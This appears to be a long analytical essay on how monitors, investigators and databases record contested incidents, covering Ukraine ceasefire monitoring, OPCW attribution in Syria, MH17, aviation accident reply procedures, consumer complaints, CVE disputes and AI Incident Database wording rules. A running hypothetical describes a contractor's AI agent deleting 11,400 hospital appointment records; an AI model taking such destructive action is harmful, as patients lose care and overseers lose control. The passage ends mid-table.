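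Naming a party had mixed results. The KLA opened a detention facility. In South Sudan, monitors found in 2014 that government forces were not meeting their obligation to help displaced people return home, yet the parties were still negotiating new ceasefires years later. The results seem to have depended more on whether the monitors had asked for something a party could easily do, and whether anyone stronger backed the request.

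A recorder who declines to judge between two accounts can also make an absurd one look as credible as a plausible one. After a mass shooting at Rakovina in January 1999, the Yugoslav government attributed the deaths to a traffic accident. The explanation was not credible, but the Kosovo mission, which had reported the incident publicly, never refuted it. Printing the physical evidence beside both accounts, as the monitors did at Sartana, partly remedies this problem without requiring a verdict.

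### Plans for a new ceasefire in Ukraine

Proposals for monitoring a future ceasefire in Ukraine try to correct these weaknesses, but they differ on where to begin. Friedrich and Mackiewicz would begin with penalties, with negotiators defining a violation and agreeing on consequences before any monitors deploy. One option is economic sanctions on Russia that would return automatically once violations passed an agreed threshold. Another is an armed force that could respond while unarmed monitors observed.

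The sanctions option would make attribution unavoidable, because someone would have to decide which shots were Russian. If the threshold were a raw count like the old one, Ukrainian fire would bring Russia closer to sanctions, and Russia could fairly complain. Friedrich and Mackiewicz also expect that any mission would need security guarantees from both countries, so the government facing the penalty would have to help protect the people collecting the evidence. They acknowledge the difficulty and advise negotiators to walk away from a deal that is too vague to monitor or has no penalties.

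In *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine*, Verjee and Sticher recommend using technology to focus on important violations instead of trying to count every event. This would make attribution more manageable. No mission can investigate 1,100 shots a day thoroughly enough to withstand a challenge from Moscow or Kyiv, but one could probably do that for the few attacks each month that kill civilians. Monitors would need a published rule for choosing which attacks to investigate, or each side would accuse the mission of favoring the other's victims.

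Better sensors could also provide some of the evidence that the old mission lacked. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) says the front line alone could be over 1,000 km long. In GCSP's *Enabling Peace* (2026), Walter Kemp proposes layers of technology on land, at sea and in the air, which would give a more accurate picture with fewer people. Earlier missions relied mainly on satellites, camera drones and fixed cameras. *Widening the ceasefire toolkit* (Egeland and Dando, 2025) argues for geophysical monitoring, which detects explosions from the vibrations and sound waves they produce.

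If such a network could locate the gun as well as the impact, a map of who held which ground would usually show which side fired. Monitors could then no longer cite a lack of evidence for not naming the violator, and the omission would plainly be a political choice. But Friedrich and Mackiewicz doubt that technology can attribute violations on its own. Armed groups jammed the old mission's drones and destroyed its cameras, and sensors cannot collect villagers' accounts. They suggest letting residents upload phone footage for monitors to verify, but warn that the parties might try to manipulate it.

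Even a record that doesn't name the violator is better than none. In UATV's *The Easter ceasefire exposed the weakness of temporary silence regimes*, the Ukrainian security expert Igor Popov argues that a pause in fighting without clear monitoring procedures quickly leads to each side blaming the other. Each army then publishes its own list of the other's violations, and outsiders have no shared record to check the lists against.

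A new mission could keep the old format of daily reports, which record times, weapons and directions, and leave a separate body to name the party responsible for the most serious attacks. Monitors at checkpoints would not have to make the accusation themselves, though the soldiers there would know that the investigators had used the monitors' crater measurements.

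## Leaving attribution to a second body

Governments have already divided this work between two bodies, for the chemical attacks in Syria's civil war and for a passenger jet shot down over eastern Ukraine. The first body establishes only that an event occurred, and the second works out who was responsible. The first can truthfully promise a suspicious government that its report will accuse nobody, which should help it to reach the site while the evidence is fresh. The second then starts with samples and statements that it might never have obtained itself. In the hospital case, the first body would confirm that 11,400 records disappeared and secure copies of the logs, and the second would use them to decide whether the contractor's agent sent the delete commands.

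### Confirming chemical attacks in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans such weapons. On 29 April 2014, after repeated allegations of attacks, it announced a Fact-Finding Mission to Syria to determine whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons. The OPCW says the mission's mandate "does not include identifying who is responsible". The mission depended partly on Syria's acceptance, and the OPCW agreed the terms of reference with the Syrian authorities (OPCW, 2024). The Syrian government, which its opponents accused of the attacks, therefore had a say in what the mission could investigate.

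The treaty did not require this limit. It provides for another type of investigation, in which OPCW inspectors examine whether a member state has used a chemical weapon (International Peace Institute, 2017).

In 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created a second body, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism. Its task was to identify, "to the greatest extent feasible", the perpetrators, organisers and sponsors of chemical attacks. It could investigate an incident only after the Fact-Finding Mission had made a finding on it.

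The mechanism chose nine cases, and in August 2016 it attributed two chlorine attacks to Syrian government forces and a sulfur mustard attack to Islamic State. It soon blamed the government for another chlorine attack. Syria answered the first findings with a 17-page critique, according to Al-Bab's *Denying the obvious*, an article on a website about the Middle East. Syria complained, among other things, that the mechanism had relied on "unprofessional and politicised" reports from the Fact-Finding Mission. The mission had accused nobody, but this did little to protect it from criticism once another body used its reports to assign blame.

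The mechanism's first mandate lasted only a year, so it needed the Security Council's support to continue. In June 2017 the Fact-Finding Mission confirmed that people in the Khan Shaykhun area had been exposed to the nerve agent sarin that April. It did not name an attacker, and its staff could not visit the site because it was too dangerous, according to the OPCW (2017). The joint mechanism blamed the Syrian government in October. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed proposals to extend the mandate that autumn, and the mechanism closed in November.

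For the next seven months, the Fact-Finding Mission could still confirm an attack, but no international body had the task of naming the attacker. In June 2018 the OPCW's member states, none of which has a veto in the organisation, voted to give that task to its staff. The resulting Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019, with a remit covering about 33 incidents that the Fact-Finding Mission had identified but the joint mechanism had not attributed, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*.

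The team's first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the village of Ltamenah in March 2017. The Fact-Finding Mission had already established that someone had used chemical weapons there. Al-Bab (2020) reported that, for one attack, the team identified the aircraft as an Su-22, the unit as the 50th Brigade of Syria's 22nd Air Division and the airbase as Shayrat.

### Two findings on one night in Douma

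The attack on Douma, near Damascus, came on 7 April 2018, after the first attributing body had closed and before the second was set up. Government forces were trying to retake the city from armed opposition groups. Two weeks later the Fact-Finding Mission was collecting samples there. Its final report, which the OPCW (2019) announced on 1 March that year, found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. The mission judged that the chemical was "likely molecular chlorine" and that two yellow industrial cylinders were a "possible" source.

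The Investigation and Identification Team reported in January 2023, almost five years after the attack. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter dropped the two cylinders between 19:10 and 19:40. The helicopter had flown from Dumayr airbase under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite government unit. One cylinder ruptured on a rooftop, and the chlorine killed 43 people the team could name. The other broke through the roof of an empty building and leaked slowly, according to the OPCW (2023).

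Both bodies used the "reasonable grounds" standard. The team defined this as a sufficient and reliable body of information, which is less than a criminal court would need. But the team had more to prove in the second finding, because it needed grounds for the aircraft, the unit and the drop as well as the gas. It reviewed 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples, sought an opinion from a toxicologist who had never worked on the case, and commissioned drop trials with cylinders. Its experts simulated almost 80,000 trajectories. The team also obtained the laboratory data behind the Fact-Finding Mission's report, so the second inquiry was partly a check on the first.

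The team still did not decide fault or liability, which the Syrian arrangement leaves to other bodies. It treated who carried out an act as a question of fact, and whether the act was wrongful as a question of law. Its reports go to the OPCW's member states, which can decide whether Syria broke the treaty, and its evidence goes to a UN body that prepares files for criminal courts.

Syria and Russia maintained that armed groups and the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation, had staged the attack with Western support. The team tested several versions of this account, including claims that people had brought bodies from elsewhere, placed the cylinders by hand and contaminated rooms with bleach. It found no concrete information to support any of them. It asked both governments for evidence. Syria did not answer, and Russia replied with a legal objection that physical evidence could not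 settle. It said the 2018 decision creating the team exceeded the OPCW's powers, so no state had a duty to help.

The team also never got into Douma. Syria had told the OPCW in May 2018 that it was keeping the cylinders in a secure place, then reported in July 2021 that they had been destroyed. The team had to rely on samples that the Fact-Finding Mission had taken at the two buildings in April 2018.

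### MH17: one crash, four decisions

On 17 July 2014, a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board investigated the cause, while prosecutors from several countries looked for suspects. Two international bodies later considered whether the Russian state was responsible.

| Body and date | Question | Standard of proof | Finding |
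|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Safety Board, 13 October 2015 | What caused the crash, and how can others avoid a repeat? | No legal standard; the Board looked for the only scenario that fitted all the evidence | A 9N314M warhead on a Buk missile, launched from a 320 km² area of eastern Ukraine |
| District Court of The Hague, 17 November 2022 | Are four named men guilty of downing the aircraft and of murder? | Dutch criminal law: lawful evidence that convinces the judges | Three guilty, with life sentences; one acquitted |
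| ICAO Council, 12 May 2025 (reasons on 30 June) | Did Russia break the treaty rule against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight? | None stated when it announced the vote | Yes |
| European Court of Human Rights, 9 July 2025 | Did Russia violate the rights of the victims and their relatives? | Beyond reasonable doubt | Yes, including the right to life |

The Dutch Safety Board identified the weapon from the damage to the wreckage and from fragments, some of them found in the bodies of the crew. Paint on the fragments matched missile parts that the Board had recovered from the area. The cockpit recorder also picked up a sound peak in its last milliseconds. Simulations then narrowed the launch site to an area of about 320 square kilometres. Finding the exact spot would have required more forensic work, which the Board said was outside its mandate.

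Others quickly filled in what the Board had left out. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian missile downed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, says Dutch report* (2015) opened by placing the launch in the rebel-held village of Snizhne. The missile's Russian manufacturer had presented a rival report hours before the Board's to try to clear Russia and the separatists.

The Board did criticise one government, Ukraine's, concluding that it had sufficient reason to close all the airspace over the east of the country, where 160 airliners had flown that day before the closure. This follows from the purpose of a safety investigation, because closing airspace is a precaution that other states can copy. The result was still lopsided, because the Board faulted the country under the flight path but not whoever shot the plane down. In July 2026, Russia's foreign ministry criticised Ukraine for leaving the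 airspace open, according to TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*.

The prosecutors could investigate without waiting for the Board. The Netherlands, Belgium, Ukraine, Australia and Malaysia formed a joint investigation team with help from the EU's judicial cooperation agency, Eurojust (2022). In the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Alternative scenarios* (2020), prosecutors told the court that the Board had ruled out accidents such as a lightning strike or a meteor collision, which helped investigators concentrate on crimes. Investigators traced the missile to a Russian army unit based in Kursk, according to DutchNews.nl (2025), and intercepted phone calls became a key part of the case against the four men (Euronews, 2022).

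The Hague court narrowed the Board's 320 km² area to a farm field near the village of Pervomaiskyi. Prosecutors had not accused any of the four defendants of firing the missile. The judges convicted Igor Girkin, Sergey Dubinsky and Leonid Kharchenko for their part in the attack and acquitted Oleg Pulatov for lack of evidence of his involvement. Identifying the weapon and the field does not establish what each man did, and the acquittal suggests that the judges treated these as separate questions. The three convicted men did not attend the trial, and Russia has refused to extradite the two who are Russian, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Files ICJ Appeal Over MH17 Plane Crash Ruling* (2025).

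The European Court of Human Rights could attribute the downing of the airliner to Russia without deciding exactly who had fired, because Russia was responsible for both its own forces and the armed separatists, according to a court statement that Dhaka Stream quoted. The court thought whoever fired had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. For the facts of the crash, it drew on the joint investigation team and the Hague judgment, according to the *Q&A* (2025) by the court's registry.

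In the wider case about the war, the court also examined in detail the reports of international monitoring missions in Ukraine. Observers' records can therefore support an attribution years later, even if nobody planned for a second body when the observers wrote them.

*Dutch Safety Board’s final report on flight MH17 crash in Ukraine* (UN News, 2015) reports that the president of ICAO's Council restated Annex 13's rule against blame when the Board released its findings. The Council later ruled under the treaty's separate procedure for disputes, however, and ICAO described that vote as the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between member states.

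Russia left the Council proceedings in 2024, complaining of bias and the lack of an independent inquiry, according to Kommersant's *МИД России*. In September 2025 it appealed to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. Russia argues that the aviation treaty does not apply to armed conflict and that the Council therefore had no power to decide the case.

Pezzano (2026), in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, responds that a state cannot use a war it started to escape its treaty duties. He concedes that this argument would be difficult to apply here, because no authoritative body has determined that Russia was the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014. If the judges accept Russia's reading of the treaty, the Council's decision will be overturned, but the findings on the warhead and the convictions will be unaffected because they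 were made separately.

### Access, delay and the missing second body

Douma is good evidence that a limited mandate can protect access. Syria admitted the Fact-Finding Mission, which could not assign blame, but refused entry to the second body, which could. Other circumstances had changed by then, and Syria objected to how the second body was created, so the mandate may not fully explain the refusal. But Syria also brought the Fact-Finding Mission its own allegations against others, even though it dismissed the mission's work as politicised. In September 2017, it reported an attack near Qalib al-Thawr, according to the OPCW (2024). MH17 adds little on this point, because nothing shows that the Board's narrower question is why it got the wreckage.

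In both cases, the clearest benefit is that the second body can start from established facts. The samples from 2018 gave the Investigation and Identification Team much of its physical evidence from Douma, and the European Court did not have to investigate the crash from the beginning. In Syria, however, whether the second body can take up an incident also depends on the first body's finding. In June 2024 the Fact-Finding Mission concluded that it had too little information to confirm the use of chemicals at Qalib al-Thawr or in another incident that Syria had reported. The attribution team cannot take up such incidents, even if someone later offers good evidence about who was there.

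Both cases were slow, but the split between the two bodies explains only part of the delay. The Hague judgment came more than eight years after the crash, but a murder trial about a missile fired in a war zone would have taken years anyway. The MH17 prosecutors worked alongside the Board, so they lost little time to the split. Under the Syrian design, the second body has to wait for the first, and for Douma it also had to wait for governments to create it. Running the inquiries in parallel would remove some of the delay, but a suspicious government might then treat them as a single inquiry.

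Accused states attacked both bodies in both cases. Russia has called the technical and criminal findings on MH17 equally dubious, and in November 2026 it said its appeal would expose the bias of investigators and courts, according to Prime's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). It accuses the ICAO Council of rubber-stamping other people's work. The Investigation and Identification Team repeated and extended much of the earlier work on Douma, and Russia rejected its authority too. A second body should check the first one's findings because they may be wrong, but it should not expect this to persuade the accused.

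One of Russia's complaints, that Council members represent governments and are not independent judges, has some substance and is a good reason to allow an appeal to a court. The criminal inquiry had a similar weakness, since Ukraine belonged to the investigation team even though Russia claimed that Ukrainian forces had fired the missile. An international tribunal might have been harder to dismiss as biased, but in July 2015 Russia vetoed a Security Council proposal to create one.

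The need for political agreement was therefore the most damaging weakness in both cases. Russia blocked the second body in the Security Council each time, so other states had to find a forum where Russia had no veto. They succeeded because Dutch courts could try the murder of Dutch citizens and the OPCW could act by majority vote. In a dispute without such a forum, the event would have been confirmed but not attributed.

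Russia voted for the joint mechanism in 2015, before the mechanism had accused anyone, and turned against it after it blamed Syria. States that want a second body should therefore create it before they know whom it will investigate, and give it a mandate that does not come up for renewal just after it has blamed one of their allies.

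## Recording the objections of the parties

Most disputed incidents never go to a second body. If the hospital and the contractor disagree with a report on the lost appointments, that report may be the only place where the public could learn why. Many recorders therefore give named parties a right of reply, which lets them comment on a record or contest it. The recorder can then publish before everyone agrees. The details of the procedure matter, especially how long a party has to object and whether its objection appears where readers will see it.

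### The draft report in aviation

Under paragraph 6.3 of Annex 13, the investigating state must send its draft final report to the states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, the operator's state, the state that instituted the investigation (if different), and any other state that took part. ICAO asks these states for "significant and substantiated comments" within 30 days, and the investigating state must allow 60 if one of them needs more time. ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2010), an earlier edition of the annex, gave every state 60 days from the start.

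The investigating state must then either amend the draft to include the substance of a comment that arrived on time or, if the state that sent it wishes, append the comment to the final report. In the 2010 edition, ICAO restricted appended comments to specific technical points on which the states could not agree, which would keep complaints about tone out of the appendix.

Airlines and manufacturers take part through governments. ICAO recommended in 2010 that the airline receive the draft through its own state, and the manufacturer through the states of design and manufacture. A country whose citizens died has fewer rights. Its expert can visit the site, see facts already approved for release and receive the final report, but the country sees the draft only if it has another role in the investigation. Nobody who receives the draft may publish it, so bereaved families usually learn of a disputed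 finding when it is too late to change it.

ICAO makes some allowance for the time consultation takes. According to IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a state that cannot publish its final report within twelve months must release an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. If it publishes neither promptly, another participating state can ask permission to release a statement on the safety issues, and may go ahead if it gets no reply within 30 days. Other airlines can therefore learn of a hazard while governments still disagree about the cause.

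The United States also takes objections from companies and unions directly. Any party the NTSB has admitted to an investigation may submit its own findings, probable cause and safety recommendations by a date the lead investigator sets, according to the NTSB's *Proposed findings* (2017). The NTSB puts these submissions in a public docket, together with any later petitions to reconsider the Board's conclusions. They are easy to find there, but someone who reads only the Board's report will miss them.

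### EgyptAir 990

The consultation works poorly when the parties dispute the central finding. EgyptAir flight 990, a Boeing 767, dived into the Atlantic south of Nantucket on 31 October 1999, about half an hour after leaving New York for Cairo. All 217 people aboard died. Egypt was responsible for the investigation because the plane was registered there and crashed in international waters, but it delegated the work to the NTSB.

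The recorders captured most of the sequence. The captain left the cockpit, and the relief first officer, alone at the controls, said "I rely on God" several times. The autopilot disconnected, the throttles moved to idle and the nose went down. The captain returned and asked what was happening. The two halves of the elevator, the tail surface that raises and lowers the nose, then moved in opposite directions, and the engines' fuel levers moved to cutoff.

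In 2002 the NTSB attributed the crash to the relief first officer's control inputs and said it had not determined the reason for them. It took the split elevator as a sign that the captain was pulling while the relief first officer pushed. The year before, Egypt's civil aviation authority had denied that the relief first officer dived the plane deliberately, and considered a mechanical failure in the elevator controls the likely cause.

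The American account has better support. The NTSB tested the failures that Egypt proposed and found none that matched the recorded motion of the aircraft, and a jammed elevator does not by itself explain why the throttles and fuel levers moved. But each government had an interest in its own conclusion, because Egypt owned the airline and Boeing is American. ICAO now suggests delegating an investigation as a remedy for conflicts of interest, but this can replace one conflict with another if the work goes to the country that built the plane.

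The NTSB had not given a motive, but this did little to make its finding acceptable to the Egyptian authorities. The public had two official accounts of the same recordings. A joint list of the recorder data that both sides accepted, with each authority's interpretation beside the disputed items, would have let readers compare the accounts without reading both reports.

### Ethiopian 302

The second case involved a narrower disagreement, but the consultation itself went wrong. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Just after takeoff, a sensor on the left side began giving a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. After the crew retracted the flaps, the false reading caused the flight-control software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly.

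Ethiopia's investigators, the NTSB and France's accident investigation bureau (BEA) agreed that MCAS was a major cause, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). They disagreed about why the sensor failed and how much the crew had contributed.

The Ethiopian report attributed the sensor failure to probable production defects. The BEA objected that wind-tunnel tests and modelling left only one explanation, an impact with an object, most likely a bird. The sensor's manufacturer did the tests and modelling, and it had an interest in finding that a bird was the cause rather than a production defect. But the objection was still well founded, because the NTSB found no evidence of such a defect and noted that the Ethiopian investigators had not searched for bird remains below the point where the sensor failed.

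The BEA asked for five more contributing factors related to the crew. Four concerned the pilots, who had not followed the procedures for a stall warning and unreliable airspeed, and had left the engines at takeoff thrust as the plane went too fast. The fifth was that the airline had sent out the new information about MCAS only through an electronic document system, so it could not check whether pilots had read and understood it. That factor is probably the most useful for prevention, because any airline that briefs its pilots this way can change the practice.

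The French BEA and the American NTSB received a draft in early 2021. Dissatisfied with the subsequent revisions, both asked Ethiopia to append their comments. The final report appeared on 23 December 2022. According to the NTSB (2022), it linked to an outdated version of the American comments, so the NTSB took what it called the "unusual step" of publishing the current version itself. The BEA (2023) complained that its comments were not in the appendix either. Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* recounts that the report linked to a BEA document that lacked the comments the bureau had finally asked Ethiopia to include.

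Ethiopia had also changed the text after the last draft the Americans saw. Fear of Landing reports that Ethiopia used some of the changes to reply to American objections, so the NTSB could not answer before publication. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, called this "unprecedented" in The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023). In further comments published in January, the NTSB said a finding about the lack of MCAS documentation for crews was misleading, because Boeing had sent operators the information four months before the crash. Ethiopia's investigators had a fair point here too, since Boeing's bulletin did not mention that MCAS works only when the flaps are up.

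The BEA also objected to cuts in the published cockpit transcript, which removed passages showing the first officer's difficulties. Annex 13 allows an investigating state to publish only the parts relevant to its analysis. A state that leaves the crew's performance out of its analysis can therefore also leave out the best evidence for the objection, without openly rejecting the objection.

ICAO's procedure provides no arbiter for such a case, so the investigating state decides whether it has complied with paragraph 6.3. The other states can only publish their comments themselves. France and the United States could do so and expect press coverage, but anyone who downloads the Ethiopian report still gets a document without the current objections. A link is a poor substitute for an appendix because the author can link to the wrong file.

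### A manufacturer's reply on SaferProducts.gov

Consumer complaints need a quicker procedure, because there may be thousands and nobody investigates most of them first. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission launched the database SaferProducts.gov in March 2011 under a 2008 law. Consumers, doctors and public bodies can submit "reports of harm", which also cover risks that have not yet hurt anyone. The database had received more than 11,500 complaints by December 2012, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2012).

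The agency aims to send each report to the manufacturer within five business days, without the name of the person who filed it unless that person agrees. It normally publishes the report ten business days later. The manufacturer can write a comment and ask the agency to publish it next to the report. The agency does not vouch for either text and states this in a disclaimer on the site.

A manufacturer that wants to do more than comment can claim that the report is "materially inaccurate". It has to show that the information is false or misleading in a way that would matter to a reasonable consumer deciding about the product. The agency can reject the claim, correct the report, add information to it or leave the report out of the database. A claim made before publication delays the report by up to five more business days. After that, the agency generally publishes the report even if it has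 not decided on the claim. Anyone can make such a claim about a report or a manufacturer's comment, before or after publication.

Under this arrangement, a company that thinks the customer misused the product can explain this in a comment and let readers judge. If the company did not make the product at all, it has a stronger case for having the report removed, because a comment cannot make a report filed under the wrong company's name useful.

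### Company Doe

In 2011 a local government agency submitted a report that connected a company's product with the death of an infant. According to the redacted court opinion in *Company Doe v. Tenenbaum*, the company wrote to the commission that the report was materially inaccurate. The commission offered to publish a version with part of the text removed, according to Courthouse News Service, but the company opposed publication in any form. In October 2011 it sued under the name "Company Doe" and asked the court to seal the case.

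The court in Maryland ruled for the company the following July, after nine months of sealed proceedings. It found that the report did not adequately link the product to the harm, and it called the commission's decision to publish "arbitrary and capricious". That decision rested on odds "significantly lower than a coin flip", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Federal Court Holds that CPSC's Decision to Publish Report of Harm* (2012). The court released its 73-page opinion in October with key passages blacked out. The expert evidence stayed sealed, so outsiders could not check how anyone had arrived at the odds.

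A less than even chance that a report describes a real defect is a good reason not to hold a company liable, but a weaker reason to keep the report out of a database meant to detect hazards early. One report with a 30 per cent chance of describing a real defect proves little, but twenty independent ones about the same product would justify an investigation, and nobody can count them if each is excluded for being weak on its own. However, a parent who reads that a product may have killed a child will probably not estimate the odds, and the manufacturer's comment may not repair the damage.

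Crowell & Moring's *Federal Appeals Court Hears Argument Regarding Sealing of 'Company Doe' Challenge* (2013) reported that the commission had dropped its appeal. Public Citizen and two other consumer groups continued to appeal, but they were contesting only the secrecy, so the order against publishing the report stood. In April 2014 the appeals court ordered the records unsealed. According to Law Journal Newsletters (2014), Judge Henry Floyd wrote that a company's wish to protect its image does not override the public's right of access to court.

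On 8 May 2014 the baby-carrier maker Ergobaby announced that it was Company Doe, Law360 reported. The company had kept the report out of the database, but press coverage now connected its name with an infant's death, and probably brought more publicity than one entry among thousands would have. The ruling makes it harder for other companies to challenge a report secretly, but no harder to challenge one publicly.

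### The "disputed" tag for software flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, or CVE, gives each publicly known security flaw in software a number, so that people discussing a flaw know they mean the same one. Several hundred organisations assign the numbers, including many software companies for their own products. The parties often dispute whether there is a flaw, because the maker may regard the behaviour as intended.

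Under the programme's current rules, anyone, including the maker, can take a disagreement to the organisation that assigned the number. That organisation can correct the record, mark it as rejected if it accepts that there is no vulnerability, or keep it with the tag "disputed". A party that is still dissatisfied can appeal to the organisation above it in the programme's hierarchy. The programme used to put the word "disputed" at the start of the description but now stores it as a separate tag that software can read. The tag means that the programme takes no position on who is right and encourages readers to follow the references and decide for themselves.

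CVE-2023-48022, for example, concerns Ray, a program for spreading AI workloads over many computers. Anyone who can reach a Ray system over a network can run any code on it by sending it a job. The researchers who reported this in 2023 considered it a critical flaw. Ray's developer, Anyscale, replied that its documentation tells customers to run Ray only inside a strictly controlled network. The record has the "disputed" tag, a description of the attack and a sentence giving Anyscale's position.

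This is a very good record of the dispute. It is short, and both sides would recognise their own view in it. But many security teams use scanning tools instead of reading records one by one, and some of these tools leave disputed entries out of their results. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been using the weakness for about seven months to break into exposed Ray systems, while many owners did not know they were at risk.

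Anyscale's argument was about whether the developer or the customer should have restricted access, which is a question of fault. Neither side denied that strangers could run code on an exposed system, and that was all its owner needed to know. A tag that specified the disputed point, such as "the maker disputes responsibility", would have been harder to mistake for doubt about the attack.

### What replies cost

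How much replies delay publication depends on whether the recorder waits for them. An entry on the CVE list is already public when most disputes begin, and an ordinary product complaint waits a few weeks at most. In aviation, the investigating state finishes consulting the parties before it publishes. For flight 302 the exchanges lasted almost two years, although the pandemic and the civil war in Ethiopia also slowed the inquiry. Short deadlines reduce the delay but favour parties with staff who can answer at once. Publishing undisputed facts early is better because it removes most of what a party could gain by stalling.

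Money matters most when an objection can stop publication. Company Doe could afford a lawsuit and an expert, while the local agency that reported the death had nothing to gain from defending its report in court. A recorder facing such a suit may give in to save money, regardless of the merits. Large software companies that assign CVE numbers for their own products have a less visible advantage, because they make the first decision on whether a reported flaw deserves one. A right to add a comment is much less open to abuse than a right to block publication, since the original account remains visible beside the comment.

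A reply can also make weak and strong evidence look equal. Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor at MIT whose sister died on flight 302, told reporters that the competing accounts gave secondary causes the same weight as the main one, the design of MCAS. He feared that people would believe a bird or the pilots had caused the crash. His worry is reasonable, but leaving the objections out would have hidden a weakness in the airline's training. The NTSB took a sounder approach by stating its agreement with the findings on MCAS before setting out its objections, so a careful reader could see how limited the disagreement was. Requiring objectors to identify the sentence they contest and the evidence against it would also help.

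The problem that is hardest to see is that some of the people affected never get to object. The pilots of flight 302 were dead, and their families had no right to comment on the draft. Ralph Nader, whose grandniece died in the crash, argued that nobody should point at the crew without acknowledging the stress and the conflicting alarms in the cockpit. He is famous enough for a newspaper to print that, but most bereaved relatives are not. In the hospital case, the contractor and the developer would have lawyers to draft a reply, but the patients who missed their appointments would probably not know that a record existed.

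A missing reply is also ambiguous. The party may agree with the record, may have stayed silent on a lawyer's advice, or may never have opened the email. The recorder can at least print the date it invited a comment and state that none came. It can also take statements by telephone from people without lawyers.

| Procedure | Who may object | By when | Who decides | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
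| Annex 13 consultation | The states of registry, operator, design and manufacture, the state that instituted the investigation, and other participating states | 30 days, or 60 on request | The investigating state | An amended report, or the objection in an appendix |
| NTSB submissions | Parties that the NTSB has admitted to the investigation | A date set by the lead investigator | The NTSB | The Board's report, with the submissions in a separate public docket |
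| SaferProducts.gov comment | The manufacturer | Before or after publication | The manufacturer asks for publication, and the agency does not judge who is right | The report and the comment together |
| SaferProducts.gov claim of inaccuracy | The manufacturer or anyone else | At any time; an early claim delays publication by up to five business days | The agency, and a court if someone sues | The original report, a corrected one or nothing |
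| CVE "disputed" tag | The software's maker or anyone else | No closing date | The organisation that assigned the number, then those above it | The entry with the tag, often with a note on the objection |

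## How public AI incident databases describe contested events

The AI Incident Database does not routinely send companies a draft before it publishes an entry about them. In the workflow that Atherton and McGregor set out for ordinary submissions, an editor checks the source, writes the entry and publishes it without asking the company for comments. The entry's wording is therefore a named company's main protection. Version 2 of the guide, dated 1 October 2026, has detailed rules for that wording.

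### Source reports and the editors' own account

The database keeps its sources separate from what its editors write. A "report" is a source document, and editors preserve its headline, author and date. They can remove advertisements and cookie notices but must not paraphrase or improve the text. An "incident ID" is the editors' own account of the event, with a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters and fields for the parties involved.

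If a newspaper wrote that a contractor "wiped out" a hospital's bookings, editors can archive the headline as evidence of what the newspaper claimed and give the incident a more cautious title. Keeping reports separate from incidents also prevents a long dispute from inflating the incident count. Editors normally add a lawsuit or regulator's inquiry about the same event as another report under the existing incident ID, so a company that fights a case for three years, with press coverage of every hearing, still has only one incident on record.

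The editors' account still depends heavily on the "baseline" report, the source they first build it from. Atherton and McGregor's first choice is a primary public document, such as a court filing or a recall notice, and their second is independent journalism with clear sourcing. In a dispute, the first court filing usually comes from the side that is suing, so it is much weaker evidence of what happened than of what that side claims.

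### When an AI system counts as involved

Editors call an AI system "implicated" if the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it. This but-for test covers omissions and delegated authority as well as actions and outputs. If a company's AI programme exposes employees' data only because somebody misconfigured ordinary access controls, the case is out of scope, since no AI component caused the leak. A legal citation that a chatbot invented becomes an incident once a lawyer files it in court, but normally not if a colleague catches it in a private draft.

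The answer depends on what the editor assumes the hospital's contractor would have used instead of the AI system. If the contractor would have paid a clerk to merge duplicates by hand, the appointments would probably have survived. An ordinary script with the same vague definition of a duplicate might have removed much the same records. Editors are unlikely to learn from a news article which alternative the contractor would have chosen, so they would probably include the case. Including such cases by default is sensible for an archive, but it makes an entry weak evidence that the AI was the problem.

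Atherton and McGregor warn that calling a system "implicated" does not necessarily mean that it was solely responsible, that its developer broke the law, or that anyone has proved a technical defect. For example, a voice-cloning tool that works as designed can be implicated in a fraud.

The labels for developer, deployer and harmed parties include the word "alleged", but the label for implicated systems does not, although the parties may also dispute whether a system was implicated. The definition of a deployer includes anyone who selected, operated or authorised the system. The hospital's IT staff gave the agent permission to delete records, so an editor could list the hospital as an alleged deployer as well as a harmed party. The hospital might object, but that entry would be more accurate than one that listed the contractor as the only actor.

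If nobody has publicly identified the developer, editors must not guess from the style of the output or the popularity of a product. They can enter a general role such as "chatbot developers" if the evidence supports it, or leave the developer unnamed. Older entries often carried a generic tag instead. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Unknown AI developers* page includes a 2024 case about a "purportedly AI-manipulated" video of Moldova's economy minister. The ban on guessing keeps the best-known companies from being blamed for unattributed chatbot errors.

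### One lawsuit, four titles

The title is the part of an entry that most people will see, and its wording has to follow the state of the evidence. Suppose the hospital is called Northmere, is in England, and sues the contractor, Tidyrow. It claims that Tidyrow negligently let its agent delete the appointments and that patients received treatment late. Tidyrow admits the deletion but denies that it delayed anyone's treatment. It then settles with the hospital without admitting wrongdoing. A patient sues separately, and the High Court finds Tidyrow negligent. An editor who followed the guide might write these titles:

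| Stage | Rule in the guide | Title |
|---|---|---|
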